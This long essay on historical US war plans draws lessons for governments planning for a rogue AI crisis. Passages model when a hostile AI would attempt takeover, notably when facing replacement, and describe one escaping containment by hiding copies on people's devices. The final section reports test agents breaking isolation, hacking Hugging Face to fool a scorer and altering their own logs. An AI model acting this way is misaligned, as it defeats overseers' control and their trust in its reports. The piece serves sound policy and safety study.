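Wilson's quarrel with the Joint Board in 1913 is better documented, and the lasting damage to the planners came from their own President. During a dispute with Japan, the board advised moving warships toward the Philippines. Wilson refused. The advice reached the newspapers, and Wilson, who concluded that the planners were trying to force his hand, threatened to abolish the board. The leak was probably a main cause of his decision to suspend the board's meetings the next year, after which the Army and Navy had no joint planning committee for about five years, including all of the First World War.

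### The air base near the Canadian border

Early in 1935 the House Military Affairs Committee met in closed session to hear Army officers discuss a bill for new air bases. Brigadier General Charles Kilbourne told the members about a base near the Canadian border that the bill disguised as an "intermediate station" for flights across the continent. He also said the United States might have to seize British and French islands in the Atlantic to stop an enemy from using them, according to *Chairman Rebuked*, a newspaper report of the time. The committee then printed this testimony along with its public hearings, apparently by mistake.

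The disguise probably made matters worse. Many countries have air bases near a border, but a government that hides what its base is for gives its neighbors a reason to wonder about it.

In *Letters Regarding the Perpetuation Peace and Friendship with Canada*, Roosevelt (1935) told the committee's chairman on April 29 that the officers' remarks did not represent his policy. If the committee printed secret testimony again, he would require officers to get his approval before giving any. He added that the government did not "in any of its plans or policies" envisage a change in its friendly relations with any foreign country. George Dern, the secretary of war, replied that the officers had given personal opinions and had understood that these would not be published.

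Roosevelt's statement about plans was false, because War Plan Red was in force. Dern had approved its bombing amendment six months earlier, and the Army added another Canadian target the month after the letter. Roosevelt may not have known about the plan, but Dern did.

The denial still worked, and any damage the testimony did abroad seems to have lasted only days. The news had reached New Zealand by May 1, when the Ashburton Guardian's *Publication Banned* (1935) reported, with some exaggeration, that Roosevelt had ordered the committee to stop publishing testimony. Two days later, The Spectator's *America's Unguarded Frontier* (1935) told British readers that his "vehement disclaimer" had made the affair less damaging. It also explained that the officers were worried about Japan. Congress authorized new air bases that August, and the United States and Canada signed a trade agreement in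 November.

Britain and Canada had little reason to suspect an attack, so a few remarks by two generals could not change their minds much. They also had no way to check what Roosevelt said. If a newspaper had printed War Plan Red that May, they would have seen a detailed, newly amended plan and proof that the President's assurance was untrue. By the time the plan came out in the 1970s, the three countries had been allies for decades, and its release did no visible harm.

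### "F.D.R.'s War Plans!"

On December 4, 1941, the Chicago Tribune and the Washington Times-Herald reported a secret plan for an army of 10 million men, half of whom would go to Europe in 1943 to defeat Germany. The strategy came from Rainbow Five, the American plan for fighting alongside Britain, and the figures came from the Victory Program, a study of what the country would need to beat its likely enemies. Roosevelt had ordered the study in July, and the officers who wrote it asked for 215 divisions and 8.7 million men. Senator Burton Wheeler, who opposed entering the war, wrote in 1962 that he had passed the study to the press.

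Opponents of the war took the plan as proof that Roosevelt meant to break his promise to stay out. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, called publishing it unpatriotic and argued that his department would have failed in its duty if it had not planned for every contingency. In terms of Bayes' rule, he was claiming that the plan was not evidence of Roosevelt's intentions, because any competent staff would have one whatever its government intended.

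That was a good defense of planning in general, but it was less convincing for this plan. The President had personally ordered the study, it gave a date, and American warships were already escorting convoys in the Atlantic, so Wheeler and his allies had some reason to see it as more than routine staff work.

The quarrel lasted three days, until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Nobody can say how long it would have gone on otherwise, or whether it would have led Congress to cut the Army's funding.

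German officials publicly mocked the plan and doubted that all the world's ships could carry five million men to Europe. Privately, the German general staff thought it extremely valuable. The staff reasoned that if the Americans could not arrive in force before 1943, Germany had time to prepare, and used the plan to argue for pausing the faltering invasion of the Soviet Union and concentrating forces in the west. Hitler refused, and in his December 11 speech declaring war on the United States, he cited the published plan as evidence that Roosevelt had meant to attack. He had already assured Japan of his support, so the leak probably did not cause the declaration.

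The United States was therefore lucky. Stronger German defenses in the west could have led to more Allied deaths for years. The officers who proposed them needed only the plan's dates and numbers, and did not have to decide whether the plan was a precaution. A bare announcement that the Army was preparing for a war in Europe would not have given them those details.

### An enemy nobody could mistake for a real one

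Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, later trained planners without alarming anyone by having them plan a war against zombies. Junior officers wrote CONPLAN 8888, dated April 30, 2011, while learning the Defense Department's formal planning system, according to the Hoover Institution's *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* (2011). U.S. Strategic Command's *CONPLAN 8888* (2011) opens with a disclaimer and then follows the order of an ordinary plan, including conditions for putting it into effect, legal considerations, phases and assumptions.

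The Washington Times (2014) reported that the command wanted a scenario that civilians would not mistake for a threat to their liberties or for real foreign policy. An imaginary country might have resembled a real one whose government could have complained, and a plan for riots in an imaginary American city would have been worse. Because the enemy was impossible, even a very detailed plan could not suggest hostile intent. Students could also work on it without classified information. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government documents, adds that the scenario held students' interest better.

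The officers could practice writing orders and dividing work between headquarters, but they gave up any evidence that could show they had the enemy wrong. They also risked ridicule, and seem to have expected it. *Are You Prepared for a Zombie Apocalypse* (Morgan, 2017) quotes the plan's first line, which says that the plan "was not actually designed as a joke". Some journalists joked about it anyway. The Washington Times story began by listing the zombie apocalypse among the many things for which the Pentagon had a contingency plan. This was a harmless version of roughly the misunderstanding the officers had tried to prevent.

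An invented enemy would work well in a first lesson for officials who may have to manage an AI crisis. They could learn who can issue an emergency order and how to reach a power company at night. But an invented enemy would not help them work out how fast software agents copy themselves, and it would add to the embarrassment that already surrounds the subject.

### Who would read a plan for rogue AI

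Voters might take such a plan as a sign that ministers know something they have not told anyone. Much would depend on timing. A government that publishes it alongside its plans for floods and power cuts reveals little, since Stimson's argument then applies, but the same plan will look like an admission if it is published a week after an AI system has broken into a hospital's computers.

Some parts of a plan work only if the public knows about them. RAND's players could not agree on whether civilians should destroy suspect machines, and a government that did decide would have to tell people. Other parts would frighten people. Gruetzemacher expects the most drastic class of containment measures, a widespread shutdown of power and production, to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. People who first learned of that option from a leak would have good reason to ask what else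 the government was hiding.

AI developers and their investors would read the plan to see what it might cost them. A company that found its data center first on a shutdown list might build the next one in another country, where the order would not apply. Published thresholds can also lead people to act before the thresholds are reached. In January 2016 China introduced automatic halts for its stock market, which were triggered on two of the first four trading days. Regulators dropped them after investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. A developer that saw its model approaching a known shutdown threshold might hurry in the same way, or stop running the test that would show the model had reached it.

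Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit-breakers" against accidental loss of control, modeled partly on American stock market halts, and thinks governments could introduce these safeguards now with little political risk. The Chinese case suggests that the risk depends on how well officials choose the threshold. Officials can't keep the threshold from the companies that have to act on it, but they could share the exact figure privately and publish only what a company must do when its system crosses it.

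Rival states are the hardest audience. Gruetzemacher writes that once a system has established itself in several countries, containing it will require either cooperation or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". He also mentions nuclear weapons and high-altitude electromagnetic pulses as possible means of the most extreme shutdown. A Chinese officer who obtained an American plan with an annex on these methods would be reading about ways to disable Chinese data centers, and might doubt the planners' claim that they were worried about AI.

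Even a plan confined to American networks could look like preparation for an attack, because a government about to launch a cyberattack might disconnect its own systems first to limit the retaliation. This case belongs in the bottom right corner of the table above, where the plan is detailed and the rival is already suspicious. Evidence that the rival can check would help more than a letter like Roosevelt's, which would do little good here. The government could show the rival the domestic shutdown procedure before any crisis and give notice of drills, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to do for long-range missile launches. When a real shutdown began, the government could explain it to Beijing through the private channel that RAND's players wanted.

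Being open with rivals also carries a risk. A list of the systems that must stay on, and those that nobody knows how to switch off, would help a foreign attacker as much as it would help the engineers.

### Deterring a rogue AI

AI companies train models on large amounts of text from the web, and many AI agents can search it, so future systems may well have read any plan a government publishes. Gruetzemacher argues that resilient infrastructure and credible containment would deter a hostile system by making the system less sure that a takeover could succeed.

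This can work only if the system compares the likely results of its actions, knows something about the containment measures, and believes that officials would use them. It cannot work against accidental loss of control, where no system is weighing whether to try anything. In the hostile case, suppose the system values a successful takeover at *G* and continued operation under human control at *W*, and counts failure as zero. It would attempt a takeover if

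**p > W ÷ G**

where *p* is its estimate of the chance of success. If G is 100 and W is 30, it needs a chance above 30 percent. Containment measures that lowered its estimate from 40 percent to 20 would deter it.

Now suppose the system's developers are about to replace it, so that W falls to 5. A 20 percent chance of success is then enough for it to act, and the same measures no longer deter it. Gruetzemacher similarly warns that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks. Deterrence would therefore depend partly on what a system expects to happen if it does nothing, which no containment plan controls.

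The emphasis on uncertainty is also only partly convincing. A system that cares about average results would treat a probability equally likely to be 10 or 30 percent as 20 percent. Uncertainty would deter it only if it disliked risk. But it might spend time investigating, which would give monitors a better chance of noticing it.

The most drastic measures are also hard to make credible. A system could reasonably doubt that a president would cut off a country's electricity on uncertain evidence. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes securing food, medicine and backup power in advance, so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown. This proposal is the strongest part of the argument, because the preparations would be useful even if no AI system ever noticed them.

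Publishing a plan could also help the system escape. Gruetzemacher expects a capable rogue AI to prepare countermeasures, and describes one in detail. The system splits itself into pieces, hides them on ordinary people's devices, and leaves behind a small program that follows the news. When officials appear to be lifting the containment measures, the program puts the pieces back together. A published timetable for lifting the measures would make that program easier to write.

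Whether publishing a containment measure deters a hostile system or helps it depends mostly on the measure. The government can safely publicize only measures that would work against an opponent who knew about them. Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule, assuming that an attacker knows how a cipher works and keeping only the key secret. A physical switch that no software can override would work just as well against a system that had read about it. The government can therefore publicize such a switch without weakening it, and credible containment may deter some hostile systems. But a hostile system could exploit other details if they were published, such as the order in which officials would disconnect data centers, the locations of hidden monitoring, and the names of people whose voices it could imitate.

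AI systems that are behaving normally would also read the plan. An agent that helps run a power grid may have to tell a real shutdown order from a forged one, possibly sent by another AI. If the government publishes how it issues and confirms such orders but keeps the codes secret, the agent and its human supervisors are more likely to obey the real one.

### What to publish

| | Full secrecy | Published outline, secret annexes | Full publication |
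|---|---|---|---|
| The public and developers | Learn their part during the crisis, or from a leak | Know who is in charge and what they must do | Also know which sites would go dark first |
| Rival states | May assume the worst if they find the plan | Can examine its stated purpose, but may suspect the annexes | Can examine everything, including the weak points |
| A hostile AI system | Undeterred by measures it has not discovered | Knows that containment exists, but lacks the details | Can prepare for each step |
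| Main danger | A leak that destroys trust | Annexes that contradict the outline | Evasion and sabotage |

Full secrecy was practical for War Plan Red because the Army and Navy could prepare for it alone. An AI plan would involve many outside parties, and each one makes a leak more likely. The expected cost of exposure, *S* in the break-even rule, is the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a secret plan has a 2 percent chance of leaking each year and a leak would do $100 million of harm. *S* is then $2 million a year. If publishing an honest outline beforehand cut the harm from a leak to $20 million, *S* would fall to $400,000 a year. The outline would be worth publishing if it caused less than $1.6 million of harm a year.

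Publishing a plan in full would remove the risk of a leak, but it would deliberately repeat the mistake of 1941 by giving an opponent the dates and numbers. Full publication makes sense for automatic circuit breakers and advice to the public, but it gives away too much when the plan is for use against a hostile system.

U.S. Strategic Command's *CDRUSSTRATCOM OPLAN 8010-08* (2008) is a precedent for the middle course. It is a real plan for nuclear and other strikes, written three years before the command's plan about zombies. The document is classified as secret, but its title, *Global Deterrence and Strike*, is marked as unclassified, so a foreign government could know that the United States had such a plan without knowing its targets. The cover also has blanks for numbering each copy. Keeping an AI plan in numbered paper copies would have a new advantage, because an agent that had broken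 into a government network could not read a document in a safe.

An outline would protect the government only if it were true. Suppose it promised that the plan covered only machines on the country's own territory, while a secret annex explained how to disable data centers abroad. If the annex leaked, a foreign government would see a detailed plan and a false denial at the same time. Publishing War Plan Red in May 1935 would have shown the same to a friendly government, but this one might not be friendly. A few legislators from different parties should therefore read the annexes every year and state publicly whether they match the outline.

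## How the color plans were later used

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the U.S. armed forces put Rainbow 5 into effect and left the older color plans in their files. If Red-Orange was as useful as Morton thinks, it was because of the reasoning planners had practiced in writing it.

### Atlantic first

The Army's Red-Orange estimate of 1930 started from the fact that the fleet had too few ships to attack in both oceans at once. The country could either defend in both, or attack in one and defend in the other. The estimate recommended attacking in the Atlantic and holding the Pacific with as little as possible, because Britain was the stronger of the two enemies and the northeastern states, which the country most needed to keep, were on the Atlantic side.

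The planners openly acknowledged that the enemy could choose where to strike, that the outlying possessions in the Pacific would almost certainly fall, and that Americans would have to endure "serious and humiliating defeats" there early in the war. The advantage was that American forces would fight close to home. By the time they had beaten Britain, they would be so strong that Japan might prefer to negotiate.

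Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, faced a similar choice in November 1940, with Germany and Italy in place of Britain. He described four courses, lettered A to D, in a memorandum for the President. The United States could defend the Western Hemisphere, attack Japan, help its friends equally in Europe and Asia, or prepare a strong offensive across the Atlantic while staying on the defensive in the Pacific. He recommended the last course, D. The memorandum became known as Plan Dog because "Dog" was the military's spoken word for the letter D.

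American and British officers agreed on the same priorities in secret talks in Washington early in 1941, and the joint planners copied much of that agreement into Rainbow 5 almost word for word. Roosevelt read the plan but did not approve it. General George Marshall, the Army's Chief of Staff, reasoned that the President had not disapproved it either, and went ahead. For the rest of the war, the two countries kept to the policy of defeating Germany first.

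It is hard to say how much of this came from Red-Orange. Work on that plan had virtually ended by 1935. In November 1938, after the Munich crisis, the Joint Board told its planners to study a war against Germany and Italy in the Atlantic and Japan in the Pacific. After almost six months, they recommended staying on the defensive in the Pacific and preparing a set of plans for different situations, which became the Rainbow plans.

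| Plan | Major allies assumed | Main effort | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow 1 | None | Defend the northern part of the Western Hemisphere | Finished in August 1939, never carried out |
| Rainbow 2 | Britain and France | Attack Japan across the Pacific | Still in draft when France fell |
| Rainbow 3 | None | Attack Japan from Hawaii | Never carried out |
| Rainbow 4 | None | Defend the whole hemisphere | Finished in May 1940, never carried out |
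| Rainbow 5 | Britain and France | Defeat Germany and Italy in Europe or Africa | Rewritten in 1941 without France, and put into effect that December |

Morton calls the 1939 argument "reminiscent" of Red-Orange, but he relies on the resemblance and cites no document in which Stark or the planners of 1939 referred back to it. His case is also supported by the fact that the Army had written the 1930 estimate, and Army planners were the first to argue for a defensive in the Pacific, in November 1937, when the Navy's planners still wanted to advance on Japan. But the Army had doubted for years that anyone could save the Philippines, and that was enough reason for its planners to favor a defensive.

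The reasoning behind the two plans also differed. The officers of 1930 wanted to fight Britain near American shores, where the British would be at the end of a long supply line. Stark wanted to keep Britain in the war because he thought American security depended on it. He expected to send large armies to Europe or Africa to defeat Germany, so the United States would now have the long supply line. An officer who followed Red-Orange in 1940 would have sent the fleet to the right ocean but misunderstood nearly all of its mission there.

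### Orange in the Pacific

Plan Orange more plausibly shaped a real campaign. In the 1924 version, planners meant to defeat Japan by "isolation and harassment", destroying its fleet and cutting off its trade, and hoped to avoid landing in Japan itself. In the 1938 version, the American fleet would advance west through the islands Japan governed in the central Pacific.

The Navy followed much the same route. American forces took the Marshall Islands early in 1944 and the Marianas that summer, while submarines sank most of Japan's merchant shipping. Japan surrendered in August 1945 without an invasion of its home islands, but the surrender followed two atomic bombings and a Soviet declaration of war, neither of which the Orange planners had foreseen.

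The 1924 planners were badly wrong about the Philippines. They wanted to rush reinforcements to Manila Bay in time to save it as a fleet base. The last fortress in the bay surrendered in May 1942, five months after the war began, and American troops did not land in the Philippines again until October 1944. Officers were roughly right when they later estimated that the garrison could hold out for about six months and that the fleet would take at least two years to arrive.

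Washington ignored their judgment shortly before the war. According to Defense Media Network's *Activating War Plans Rainbow 5 and Indigo 3*, until June 1941 Army planners had expected only a "temporary citadel defense" around Manila. After Germany attacked the Soviet Union, Marshall wrote to General MacArthur that the islands had become more important strategically, and the Army began sending men and equipment there. A plan's sound conclusion helps little if leaders abandon it as the crisis approaches. The planners had also considered a surprise air attack on Pearl Harbor and taken measures against it, but Japan still carried one out.

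The assumption that neither side would have allies also proved wrong. MacArthur's advance, one of the two main American advances, started from Australia, a base the Orange planners could not have counted on. Rainbow 5 had already reduced the Pacific to a holding operation when the war began, so commanders took a route and a method from Orange but fought within a different strategy.

Because officers thought a war with Japan probable, Orange's partial success lends no support to planning for wars like the one with Britain.

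### Indigo and Gray

Officers wrote Indigo, the plan for Iceland, and Gray, the plan for the Azores, in 1941, two years after the Rainbow plans had begun to replace the color system. Both have color names, and popular lists of the color plans often include them as if they had been ready when the Atlantic crisis came.

An informal draft from October 1940 preceded Gray. Early the next year the Army reviewed it and concluded that the United States did not need the Azores to defend the hemisphere. Then Roosevelt came to fear a German drive through Spain and Portugal, and on May 22, 1941, he gave the services a month to be ready to occupy the islands. According to *The Atlantic Crisis of 1941*, a chapter of the Army's official history, they worked out the main terms in five days: 28,000 troops, half of them Marines, in 41 transports and other support ships.

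Portugal, which owned the Azores, told Britain that it did not want help from the United States, a country with which it had no political commitments. The British suggested that the Americans hold off for the time being, and on June 7 the Army stopped preparing. The officers behind Gray, like the Red planners who needed Canada to fight, depended on a third country's decision.

By then Roosevelt had decided to send troops to Iceland, where a British garrison was guarding the Atlantic shipping route. The War Plans Division had not expected this. On May 7 it had ranked 17 places by how urgently the Army needed to survey them, with the Azores second and Iceland sixteenth.

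Fairchild's *Decision to Land United States Forces in Iceland, 1941* shows in detail how badly the planning went. Officers in Washington and London worked separately and disagreed about basic facts. The Washington officers thought the force would need 3,128 additional huts, while the London officers thought fewer than half as many would do. The Washington officers planned to unload the ships by lighter, which the London officers considered impossible because Reykjavik had no lighters. So many survey parties arrived that British officers were "somewhat surprised at the number of Americans" asking them the same questions. The joint planners submitted Indigo on July 1, but that same day Roosevelt decided to reinforce the British garrison instead of replacing it, which made the plan useless. A later version, Indigo 3, went into effect that September.

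The Marines were easier to reuse than either plan. The Marine Corps had ordered a regiment east from San Diego when a landing in the Azores seemed likely. The regiment was still at sea when its destination changed to Iceland, where it landed in early July. It also helped that the British and American staffs had agreed in March that American troops would take over in Iceland if the United States entered the war.

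One file on Reykjavik's piers, boats and housing would have served every version of Indigo. Similarly, a government's list of data centers and their owners would still be useful after ministers changed their minds about what to do with the centers.

### War Plan White

War Plan White was for use inside the United States. In October 1919 Brigadier General Marlborough Churchill, the Army's head of intelligence, warned that a coal strike due on November 1 would be the first step in a revolution. He thought radicals would stop the railroads and hunger would drive city people to join them. The strike brought no revolution, but in May 1920 the secretary of war ordered a plan.

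*The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1877-1945* (1997), another of the Army's official histories, reproduces an intelligence estimate from the spring of 1921 that counted 3,755,459 radicals and their followers, against an army of 160,000. Nearly two-thirds of them, 2,475,371 people, were listed as "unorganized Negroes". No surviving record shows where the numbers came from. Officers in the regional commands had no good figures, so they used the intelligence division's in their plans. The General Staff then received the same guesses a second time, from officers who seemed to be reporting on local conditions.

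Much of the division's information came from watching citizens and foreign residents. Churchill later said that his division had done no such secret work since the end of the war, but the evidence suggests otherwise. The list of suspects was long. In 1934 the planners for the region that included Washington counted "certain labor, civil liberty or pacifist groups" as "latent radicals", and another category included Black people and the unemployed.

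White also had a legal flaw. Its first instructions let regional commanders send troops when a state asked for them, without waiting for the President. The Army's chief lawyer advised that the law required a presidential proclamation, and the planners rewrote the instructions. By 1923 they had added 41 pages of legal opinions, forms and precedents. These changes improved the plan by restricting how the Army could use troops, but they did not restrict whom its intelligence officers watched.

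White required the Signal Corps to keep messages moving if revolutionaries cut the telephone and telegraph lines. This requirement hastened the creation of the War Department Radio Net, the beginning of the Army's worldwide communications system.

Two popular claims about White are harder to support. The first is that the Army used it in July 1932 against the Bonus Army, thousands of First World War veterans who had camped in Washington to demand early payment of a promised bonus. *Use of Militia, National Guard, or Federal Armed Forces* (Kapp, Ott and colleagues, 2021) lists the episode among ten occasions before 2020 when troops operated in the capital in response to violence or the threat of it. According to American Heritage (2007), MacArthur, then Chief of Staff, had been preparing for trouble for months. He would naturally have looked at the plan for domestic disorder, and his officers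 probably used some of it, but his preparations do not show which document he worked from. The earliest surviving White plan for the Washington region dates from 1934, so nobody can compare the 1932 version with what the troops did.

If the Army did use White, it applied a plan for stopping a revolution to veterans who wanted money from Congress. The planners' categories would have made this easy, since they included the unemployed and many of the marchers had no jobs.

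The second claim is that White developed into Garden Plot, the Army's plan for civil disturbances, published in February 1968. Both plans cover the same subject, and later officers may have read White. But Garden Plot came from a task group the Army set up in the 1960s, and before then the Army had put together a special staff for each new disturbance. This suggests that the Army started afresh more than it built on White. The plans may be similar only because any army asked to plan for riots will write about troops, transport and the law.

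### Britain's influenza plan

Britain entered the Covid-19 pandemic with a single pandemic strategy, which officials had written for influenza in 2011 on the view that a new virus would spread too fast to stop. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Chair's statement* (2024), issued with the inquiry's first report, describes the strategy as outdated, hard to adapt and never properly tested. The government "neither applied it nor adapted it", and eventually abandoned both the strategy and the thinking behind it. This account differs from the common one, in which the government is often said to have used the wrong plan.

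Covid-19 and influenza are both viral respiratory diseases, so they have more in common than Britain and Nazi Germany did as potential enemies of the United States. But American planners had time to adapt. They finished the final version of Rainbow 5 about two and a half years after the Joint Board's question of November 1938, and events made several drafts outdated along the way. Britain had about twelve weeks between the first reports from Wuhan and its national lockdown.

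In a rogue AI crisis, officials might have only a few days, so they could not count on being able to adapt a plan for a cyberattack. A plan for one kind of AI incident might be no easier to adapt to another. A government can test a plan's adaptability in advance by giving officials the plan and a simulated crisis that it does not quite fit. If they put the plan aside within the first hour, the planners learn that it is too hard to adapt, as Britain learned about its pandemic influenza plan only in 2020.

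### Would they have reached the same answers anyway?

The reused plans are easy to remember, but most of the others were never used. Between the world wars, the United States kept four plans for war with a great power: Orange, Red, Red-Orange and Black. It carried out none of them as written. Black was written for war with a country the United States did later fight, but for a different kind of war. Adding the five Rainbow plans, Gray and the first Indigo makes eleven plans, of which one went into effect.

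Even the planners' short-term guesses were poor. In the summer of 1939, Rainbow 2 seemed to fit the world situation best. Rainbow 4 had the lowest priority in April 1940, but a month later, with France collapsing, the planners hurried to finish it. They had also started on Rainbow 5 that May, but the fall of France made that work obsolete within weeks. Having several outlines to choose from helped them more than predicting which one they would need.

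With that many plans, some were bound to look farsighted. War Plan Red called for the Marines to seize four British island colonies, and in September 1940 the United States acquired the right to build bases in all four, mostly in exchange for 50 old destroyers. But it was clear from a map that those islands guard the approaches to the American coast and the Panama Canal, and nothing suggests that the negotiators needed Red to see this.

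Red-Orange has a similar problem, because a country with one fleet and two oceans has very few choices. Suppose, for illustration, that officers who had never seen the plan would have chosen the Atlantic 70 percent of the time, and that officers influenced by it would always have done so. Their choice of the Atlantic then multiplies the odds that the plan influenced them by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. That raises a 50 percent probability of influence to only 59 percent.

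The British, who had no plan like Red-Orange, offer a rough comparison. In the summer of 1940 their chiefs of staff told American visitors that any action against another country had to serve the main aim of defeating Germany. They had an obvious reason to think so, since Germany was bombing Britain, but the Americans had the same news from Europe. When France was about to surrender in June 1940, Marshall asked his staff whether they were not forced into "purely defensive action in the Pacific", citing the fate of the Allied fleets. The coalition studies at the Army War College also gave officers practice with such problems, in a more realistic setting.

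The same officers would probably have chosen a Germany-first strategy without Red or Red-Orange. The plans may have helped them reach that conclusion faster and accept early losses in the Pacific more calmly, because they had already worked out what a two-ocean war would require. That would have helped a small staff with little time in 1940, but nobody has measured the effect.

### Which parts of an AI plan would serve again

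War Plan White helped produce both a radio network and a file on pacifists, so it makes sense to judge each part of an AI loss-of-control plan separately.

| Part of the plan | Other crises it would serve | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup communications | Storms, power cuts, cyberattacks, war | Hardly at all |
| Contacts at data centers | Fires, floods, power shortages, cyberattacks | Pressing operators to hand over customers' data |
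| Attribution, or working out who or what is behind an attack | Any cyberattack | Blaming a convenient enemy |
| A list of services that depend on each data center | Any long outage | Choosing targets, if the list leaked |
| Monitoring of how people use AI systems | Fraud and other cybercrime | Watching lawful critics |
| Powers to cut networks | Some cyberattacks | Silencing protest |

Backup communications are the safest investment and one of the no-regret measures that RAND's players were looking for. A system built to survive power cuts in storms may not be good enough, because one meant for use against a rogue AI must also work when nobody trusts the software in ordinary telephones and computers. The government should build the network to that harder standard and use it in storms, which would also keep its operators in practice.

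Contacts with data-center operators are nearly as useful, provided that officials use them only to reach operators in an emergency. Agreeing to answer an emergency call at night does not commit an engineer to searching customers' files. If the same official asks for both, operators may stop answering.

Attribution would help in almost any cyberattack, but White shows that it matters who does it. The intelligence division gained influence by describing a large threat, and the regional offices that might have corrected its figures copied them instead. An agency that would receive new powers in a rogue AI crisis should not be the only one to decide that a rogue AI is responsible. A second team should work from the raw evidence without seeing the agency's conclusion.

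Powers to cut networks are dangerous because they are as easy to reuse as the radio network was. An order to disconnect a city works equally well whether the people in it are fighting an AI system or protesting against the government. In January 2011, Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet access during mass protests. A narrow legal definition of the emergency, a time limit and a quick court review would help. Plan White's lawyers had the right idea, but they became involved only after the first plan was in force.

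As with Red-Orange, reuse counts as a benefit of the plan only if it would not have happened without the plan. Suppose the reusable parts of the $3 million plan in the earlier break-even example seem to be worth $2 million a year. If the government would have bought half of them for storms anyway, only $1 million counts, and the break-even probability rises from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

Misuse can matter much more. Suppose the powers to cut networks account for half of the $1 billion of damage the plan would avert, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone abuses them and does $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million a year, more than the whole plan costs to keep. On these figures, the powers belong in the plan only if the chance of a rogue AI crisis is above 1 percent a year, while the rest of the plan is worth keeping if that chance is above 0.4 percent.

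## How governments judge and prepare for loss of control

Governments rarely plan for a crisis until officials accept that it is plausible. British officials judge plausibility through the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document whose 2019 edition listed about 130 dangers. The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) explains how a danger got onto the list and argues that the process handled extreme ones badly.

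### The reasonable worst case

Each government department looked for dangers in its own field. For each danger, it wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which falls between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one. Officials scored the scenario from one to five for impact, and again for likelihood over the next two years. Each extra point stood for a tenfold increase. Scientific advisers and ministers reviewed the results, and each danger had one department responsible for preparing for it.

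War Plan Red would probably have done badly under these rules, because the Army thought a war with Britain was very unlikely in the near future.

A rogue AI scenario can drop out in the same way before anyone plans for it. An official who thinks it could happen in ten years but not in two has a reason to leave it out. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national center for data science and AI, wanted officials to also consider a risk's "velocity", meaning how quickly it can go from unlikely to likely. AI is an obvious case, because at the pace METR reported in November, the time horizon of AI systems would grow about a hundredfold between two editions of the list.

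The word "reasonable" can exclude even more than the time limit. Suppose, for illustration, that officials considered three versions of an AI crisis:

| Scenario | Chance in two years | Damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into a few companies | 50% | £100 million | £50 million |
| AI agents cut off a region's power for a week | 2% | £10 billion | £200 million |
| People lose control of a system that has copied itself widely | 0.1% | £1 trillion | £1 billion |

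An official who had to choose one reasonable worst case would probably pick the power cut and reject the last scenario as far-fetched, which would leave out 80 percent of the expected damage. But if the last scenario's true chance were 0.001 percent, its expected damage would be only £10 million, and leaving it out would be sensible. Nobody can yet show which estimate of its chance is closer to the truth, so officials who judge it by whether it seems plausible are settling an open dispute by instinct.

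The assessment's impact scale stops at five, so a disaster ten times worse than one that already scores five gets no extra points. The committee thought that likelihood estimates could easily be uncertain by a factor of ten, and that the assessment had a "bias against low likelihood-high impact risks".

Governments can also list a danger in too mild a form. The public 2017 register rated the likelihood of new infectious diseases at four out of five, but its estimate was that several thousand people would fall ill and no more than 100 would die. By November 2021, Covid-19 had killed more than 166,000 people in Britain. Officials had rehearsed a large outbreak of another coronavirus in 2016, so they could imagine something worse than the register described. A department could make the same mistake with AI if it lists a weekend of cyberattacks by AI agents and believes it has dealt with rogue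 AI.

The government has since lengthened the window to five years for accidents and natural disasters, but kept it at two years for deliberate attacks. A rogue AI crisis could fall into either category. The public register of 2023 treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that gradually weakens a country. The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 has a section on understanding such risks better. The chronic category is reasonable for gradual dependence on AI, but a sudden crisis classified that way could miss the emergency planning that the main list triggers.

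Some of the committee's witnesses wanted officials to plan for consequences and worry less about causes. Sir David Spiegelhalter, a statistician, and Alexandra Freeman pointed out that the knock-on effects of different disasters are often very similar. Officials could therefore prepare for a long power cut without accepting rogue AI as plausible. But the government drew its shared planning assumptions from the dangers already on the list. Those assumptions would omit an effect peculiar to rogue AI, such as software agents that copy themselves faster than engineers can remove them, unless someone had added the scenario to the list.

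### A warning from MI5

On October 16, 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, he said MI5 needed to think about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". He added that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios".

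McCallum's speech probably helped by making the subject less embarrassing for other officials to raise, although he gave no odds or new evidence. By January the House of Lords had scheduled a debate on a question that quoted him.

### The break-ins of 2026

The evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with their usual safeguards removed. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them.

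OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents were responsible.

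The agents had also tampered with the records of their actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. It could not rule out others, because the volume of material forced it to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Its inquiry also did not cover a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

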